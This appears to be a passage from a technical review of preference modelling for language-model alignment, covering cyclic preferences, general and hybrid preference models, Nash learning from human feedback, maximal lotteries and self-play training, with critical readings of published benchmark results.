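Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, noticed that points on the circle cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The cycle's members would all have to lie within the half-circle ahead of that response, but responses within a half-circle have an order from first to last, so they cannot form a cycle. Four numbers per response are enough, because one pair can represent the cycle and the other can make the extra response beat every member of it.

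They also make a stronger claim in their theorem: however many numbers each vector has, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent a response that beats every member. The proof does not establish this, because it fixes the cycle's vectors, using the same circle in every pair of numbers, and shows only that no further vector beats them all. Other vectors can represent the same cycle, and the construction with four numbers works for a cycle of any length. The model may still need more numbers if it also has to match the exact win rate for every pair of responses.

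Huang and colleagues' hybrid model adds an ordinary reward r to a general preference score c:

s(1, 2) = r(1) − r(2) + c(1, 2).

The cyclic score c is bounded, so a response with a high enough reward beats every member of any cycle, provided the implementation's cap on the reward is high enough. Apart from the rule that fixes the length of the vectors, a hybrid with two cyclic numbers is a special case of the general model with four numbers, in which the first pair is (r, 1) and the second is the cyclic vector. If the hybrid does better, it must be because it is easier to train, since it can't represent anything the general model can't.

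The split resembles the projection that Xing used to separate score differences from circulation. It fully separates the two only if the cyclic part averages to zero over all responses, which requires the vectors to average to zero. In one trained hybrid with vectors of length one, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). The supposedly cyclic part therefore also contained some of the ranking, so its size does not measure how cyclic the judgements were.

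### Tests on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues built datasets of cyclic preferences to test whether their model could learn them. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings of responses on four criteria (instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness). They looked for three responses to the same prompt where A was rated higher than B on one criterion, B higher than C on another, and C higher than A on some criterion. They then labelled A as preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The labels did not include the criterion that had decided each comparison. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, with each dataset leaving out one of the four criteria.

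The general preference model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry reward got between 50% and 63%. Any ranking must get at least one comparison in a three-way cycle wrong, so a single reward could have achieved at most 67%. The general preference model trained for 50 passes through each dataset, and its accuracy was measured on the same dataset, though with different pairs. The results therefore show that the model can learn a cycle, but they are little evidence of whether it would recognise one on a new prompt.

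No person expressed these cycles either, and they exist only because the researchers switched criteria between comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also offer examples that they regard as cycles under unchanged criteria. In one, three responses are meant to describe an arts centre in Jackson, Mississippi. A confuses it with other institutions, B gets basic facts wrong, and C describes a different museum. Zhang and colleagues explain the cycle by saying that some evaluators would prefer B to C while others would prefer C to A, which is a disagreement between people. The ratings total 17 points for C, 14 for A and 13 for B, so they contain no cycle.

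Huang and colleagues extended the test with a fourth response that was rated higher than the other three on all the selected criteria. Half of the six comparisons involved this response. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned that it always wins, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner than a general model with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. A general model with only two numbers failed to learn the cycle, as we would expect from the half-circle argument.

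### Benchmarks of right and wrong answers

On ordinary data the differences are much smaller. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same 80,000 comparisons, starting from two small open language models released in 2024. They tested the trained models on RewardBench 2, where a model usually picks the best of four responses. The table gives the average score over the benchmark's six sections.

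| Preference model | From Gemma-2B | From Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward (Bradley-Terry) | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General preference model | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid | 57.63 | 70.95 |

The general model gains half a point over a single reward with Gemma and nothing with Llama. The hybrid gains 1.7 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. The comparison slightly favors the cyclic models, because it uses the better of two sizes for each of them but only one result for the single reward. The other size of the general model scored 55.32 with Gemma, below the single reward.

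Design details unrelated to cycles affect the scores about as much. Removing the multiplier computed from the prompt lowered the Gemma hybrid's score by 1.14 points. Removing the rule that fixes the vectors' length raised the larger Llama hybrid's score by 0.58 points, above every score in the table. Each configuration has only one score, so we can't tell how much of these differences comes from chance variation in training.

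Huang and colleagues highlight the benchmark's "Ties" section, where several answers are equally valid and all should rank above the wrong ones. Scores there move in steps of 1/102, so the hybrid leads the single reward by two questions with Gemma and one with Llama.

Results on an older version of the benchmark seemed to favour the general model much more strongly. With Gemma-2B, Zhang and colleagues reported 82.29 for their best general model and 74.85 for a single reward, a gap of 7.44 points. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, the gap was 1.23. The general model's scores hardly differed between the two papers at the sizes both tried (80.3 to 80.4 in one, 80.8 to 81.0 in the other). The single reward's score rose by almost five points, to 79.76, so most of the original lead probably came from a poorly trained baseline.

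These benchmarks barely test cycles. Each question tests whether the model prefers a good answer to some bad ones, so a model that gave every good answer a reward of 1 and every bad one a reward of 0 would get a perfect score. The score doesn't depend on how the model ranks the bad answers among themselves, which is where a cycle could occur. A cyclic model can score higher only by being better at telling good answers from bad ones, perhaps because its extra numbers make training easier.

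### The objective of Nash learning

A developer still has to decide what a language model should say when preferences are cyclic. In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a method called Nash learning from human feedback, and Gokul Swamy and colleagues studied a similar approach that year. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each is trained to produce the answer that people would choose. The aim is to find a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

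Write P(y, y′) for the probability that a labeller chooses response y over y′. For one prompt, policy π beats policy π′ with probability

P(π, π′) = Σ π(y)·π′(y′)·P(y, y′), summed over all pairs of responses,

and Nash learning looks for the π that maximises the smallest value of P(π, π′) over all opponents π′.

Subtracting one half from the win probability does not change which policy is best. Call the result φ(π, π′). The weights π(y)·π′(y′) add up to 1, so the half can go inside the sum:

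φ(π, π′) = Σ π(y)·π′(y′)·[P(y, y′) − ½].

This expression is linear in each policy's probabilities. One of the two responses has to win, so P(y′, y) = 1 − P(y, y′), and swapping the policies changes the sign of φ. Fishburn's SSB utility has exactly these two properties. Here the policies are the lotteries, and the value for each pair of sure outcomes is the win probability minus one half.

The minimax argument for SSB utility therefore applies. The best policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, which makes it a maximal lottery. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also identifies this policy with the maximal lotteries voting rule. When the labellers have ordinary rankings, each entry in the table is half the majority's margin, measured as a share of the votes, so Nash learning and the voting rule choose the same lottery.

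Nash learning can produce a different result from reward training even when there is no majority cycle. In Xing's example, Nash learning would always answer A, although the fitted reward ranks B first.

In practice developers add the usual penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the condition that the best policy then satisfies. In terms of probabilities, it is

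π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(P(y, π)/β),

where π₀ is the first-stage model, P(y, π) is the chance that y beats an answer from π itself, and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is not linear in the policy's probabilities, so the penalised objective is no longer an SSB utility. Its solution is a smoothed maximal lottery that stays closer to the first-stage model when β is larger.

#### Two kinds of bilinearity

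Like an SSB utility, the formula in the general preference model is skew-symmetric and bilinear, but it is linear in the vectors that describe responses, whereas an SSB utility is linear in the probabilities that a policy gives to responses. Suppose response A has log-odds of 4 of beating response C, and response B has log-odds of 0. A response whose vector is halfway between those of A and B has log-odds of 2 and beats C 88% of the time. A policy that picks A or B by a fair coin toss beats C only 74% of the time, the average of A's 98% and B's 50%.

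Nash learning doesn't need the vectors, because any table of win probabilities defines an SSB utility over policies as long as the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1. A model that reads both responses together can supply these probabilities if the order of the responses doesn't affect its predictions.

Zhang and colleagues' own training method, general preference optimization, maximises expected log-odds instead of win probability. Expected log-odds are also an SSB utility over policies, but with a different table, which can change the optimal policy. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. C's share of the maximal lottery is 71% with win probabilities and 85% with log-odds. The share grows with the strength of the preference for A over B, and log-odds give that lopsided comparison more weight. If the data fit the Bradley-Terry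 model exactly, expected log-odds equal a difference in expected reward, and the method reduces to ordinary reward training.

### One response or a mixture

Liu and colleagues showed that, when no two responses tie, Nash learning without a penalty gives a single response if that response beats every other by a majority, and otherwise gives a mixture of at least three responses.

The best policy never mixes just two responses if one of them beats the other. The policy ties with itself, and no response it uses beats it, so each of those responses must tie with the policy as a whole. In a mixture of two responses, each can win or lose only against the other, so a tie with the mixture would mean a tie between them.

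Liu and colleagues see mixtures as a way to preserve minority preferences, which training on a reward tends to wipe out. Reward training without a penalty does collapse to one response, but so does Nash learning whenever one response has a majority against each of the others. In the simplest case, given by Kim and colleagues, slightly more than half of the population prefers one of two responses. Both methods then always give that response, and a tiny shift in opinion would switch all the output to the other.

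When the policy mixes, the proportions need not match the sizes of the groups. For example, suppose Condorcet's three rankings are held by groups of different sizes, with 45% of people ranking A > B > C, 30% ranking B > C > A, and 25% ranking C > A > B. A beats B with 70% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 55%. The maximal lottery gives A 50%, B 10% and C 40%. C gets four times B's probability, although fewer people rank it first.

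Random output is easier to defend when people disagree than when a judge is confused about a fact. If the judge's preferences among three different figures form a cycle, choosing among them with equal probability gives a wrong figure at least two thirds of the time. Nash learning treats both cases alike because it uses only the win probabilities.

### Training by self-play

A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so developers approximate the solution by letting the model compete with itself. In self-play preference optimization, a method that both Zhang's and Huang's groups used, the update from round t to round t + 1 is

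πₜ₊₁(y) is proportional to πₜ(y)·exp(η·P(y, πₜ)),

where η sets the size of the step. In each round of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the current model wrote five responses to every prompt, and the preference model estimated how often each would beat the group. Training then made responses with a win rate above one half more likely and the others less likely. They did this for three rounds.

The first round cannot make use of cycles because each response has a single win rate against a fixed opponent, and that win rate works just like a reward. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that the first step of a closely related Nash learning procedure is the same as training on each response's average score against the starting model. The cyclic part of the preferences matters only from the second step, once the opponent has changed.

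Over many rounds, the policy may move around the cycle. If it gives A too often, C wins more often because it beats A, so C's probability rises. B's probability then rises because B beats C, followed by A's because A beats B. The standard guarantee therefore covers the average of the policies from all rounds. For a suitable step size, the average policy's distance from an equilibrium, measured in win probability, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. This guarantee is weak after three rounds, and the benchmark results are for the model from a single round, not the average. Other versions add another penalty to make the latest policy converge, but Koriyama and Liang point out that this makes each update harder to compute.

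Koriyama and Liang also prove that if the cyclic part of the preferences is small, the Nash solution stays close to the policy trained on average scores. Cycles in chatbot votes are mild, so this result is reassuring for developers who use a single reward. But the theorem measures the cyclic part after dividing the preferences by the weight of the penalty, so even mild cycles can count as large when the penalty is weak.

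### Win rates after training

Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of preference model to train an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, then tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI grader compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Graders tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a win rate that corrects for length. The table shows the results after three rounds, with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader. Each cell lists the single reward's figure first and the general preference model's second.

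| Size of preference model, and what training maximises | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Extra length with general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, win probability | 42.1, 45.6 | 40.0, 36.1 | 17% |
| 2B, log-odds | 44.2, 48.3 | 42.2, 37.7 | 20% |
| 8B, win probability | 40.9, 41.6 | 42.6, 39.5 | 22% |
| 8B, log-odds | 38.6, 41.5 | 40.4, 39.0 | 65% |

The general model does better in every raw comparison but worse whenever length is controlled for. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may favour comprehensive answers, which the length correction penalises. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that training taught the model to write longer answers. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the training objective for length, the length-controlled win rates after one round (with a different grader) were 45.55% for the general model and 45.51% for the single reward.

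Huang and colleagues got better results with the hybrid. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds and also tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The columns show which language model the preference model was built from.

| Preference model in training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled: Gemma-2B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled: Llama-3.1-8B | Arena-Hard: Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard: Llama-3.1-8B |
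|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 40.1 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| General | 40.3 | 41.1 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| Hybrid | 43.0 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid with changing weights | 44.8 | 41.9 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

With the Gemma preference model, the last row scores 4.7 and 5.9 points higher than the single reward. These gains are large enough to take seriously, and longer answers explain little of them, because average length rose by only 3%. With the Llama preference model, the gains are about one point. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the hybrid with changing weights scored 8.24 and 7.86 out of 10 in the two settings, compared with 8.07 before this training.

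The changing weights make it doubtful that cycles are responsible. In round t, the method multiplies the reward part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so over the three rounds the reward part has weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58, and the cyclic part has weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. The most successful method in the table therefore ignores the cyclic part in the first round and gives it less than half its normal weight in the other two. When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule with the Llama preference model, so that the cyclic part came first, the length-controlled win rate fell from 41.9% to 38.7%. They interpret this as evidence that it helps to learn general quality before finer distinctions, but we would also see this drop if the cyclic part mostly added noise. Training on a plain Bradley-Terry reward with the same amplification would help to decide between these explanations.

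#### Graders and fixed opponents

All these win rates come from AI graders. Huang and colleagues found that one grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a human evaluator on 88% of 500 pairs of responses. Two other OpenAI graders also ranked the three methods in the same order, with the changing-weights hybrid first and the single reward last. The ranking is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one grader, though graders from one company may share biases, and one person's judgments are weak evidence of what people in general prefer.

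A deeper problem is that AlpacaEval uses one fixed opponent. Each response then has a single probability of winning, as in the first round of self-play, so a policy could maximise that probability with an ordinary reward. Nash learning, however, is meant to produce a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. Testing this would require training new opponents to beat each policy and comparing how often they win.

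### Other ways to use the comparisons

Nash learning averages over prompts and people, so a policy with a good average can still fail badly for some of them. A policy that wins 55% of the time on every prompt has the same score as one that wins 60% of the time on nine prompts in ten and 10% on the rest. The second may be much worse if the prompts it does badly on are about suicide. Horwitz and colleagues propose replacing the average with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. The payoff is then generally no longer linear in the opponent's policy, so the link with SSB utility is lost. They prove that a unique equilibrium still exists and that self-play can find it.

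#### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues want the policy to reflect how many people support each response. Pairwise votes give only an upper limit on how many people rank a response first. If only 30% of people prefer B to A, at most 30% can have B as their first choice. For each response, the method takes the lowest limit across all its rivals and makes the response's probability proportional to it. For the population with shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, the limits for A, B and C equal those shares, so the policy matches the groups exactly. In general, the limits add up to more than 100% and the match is only approximate.

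Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee every group some share and always choose a response that beats all the others by majority vote. With only two responses, for example, always choosing the majority winner would leave the minority with no share. A parameter in their method lets the developer move gradually from proportional shares towards choosing a majority winner.

They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Reward training's choice beat a randomly chosen film 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for Nash learning and 59.9% for the proportional method. This measure favours reward training, because the film with the highest Borda count is by definition the one that does best against a random film. But reward training and Nash learning gave some groups' favourite films no chance, while the proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its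 fair share. By misreporting its preferences, a group could raise its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under reward training and 1.2 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 under a version of the proportional method that leans slightly towards majority winners.

The results for language models are less clear. When Kim and colleagues trained a small model to name a favourite colour, proportionality reduced its win rate against the original model from 86% to 62%. On a more realistic dataset, the differences were small, partly because the experiment relied on another AI model's estimates of which group each answer would suit.

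#### Moving from one answer to the next

Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is too pessimistic, since a deployed model doesn't face an opponent trying to beat it. They propose a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. Starting from an answer x, it draws a new answer y with probability proportional to

π₀(y)·exp(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. Repeating this step leads to a stable distribution over answers, whatever the starting point. For Condorcet's three voters and a first-stage model that gives A, B and C equally often, the distribution is even, as under Nash learning. When cycles are mild, the two methods give nearly the same policy.

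The chain can also help someone who keeps asking for another answer. Suppose one of the three voters wants their favourite. If each attempt is an independent draw from the even mixture, they need three attempts on average. If each new answer is the one that most people prefer to the last, they need two on average, because the chain goes through all three answers before repeating any.

But that extreme version of the chain can fail to find an answer that beats all the others. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which every majority is 90%, and a fourth answer, D, beats each of them with 51%. Nash learning without a penalty always gives D. A chain that starts at A moves to C, then B, then back to A, because at each step one of the three beats the current answer by a larger majority than D does.
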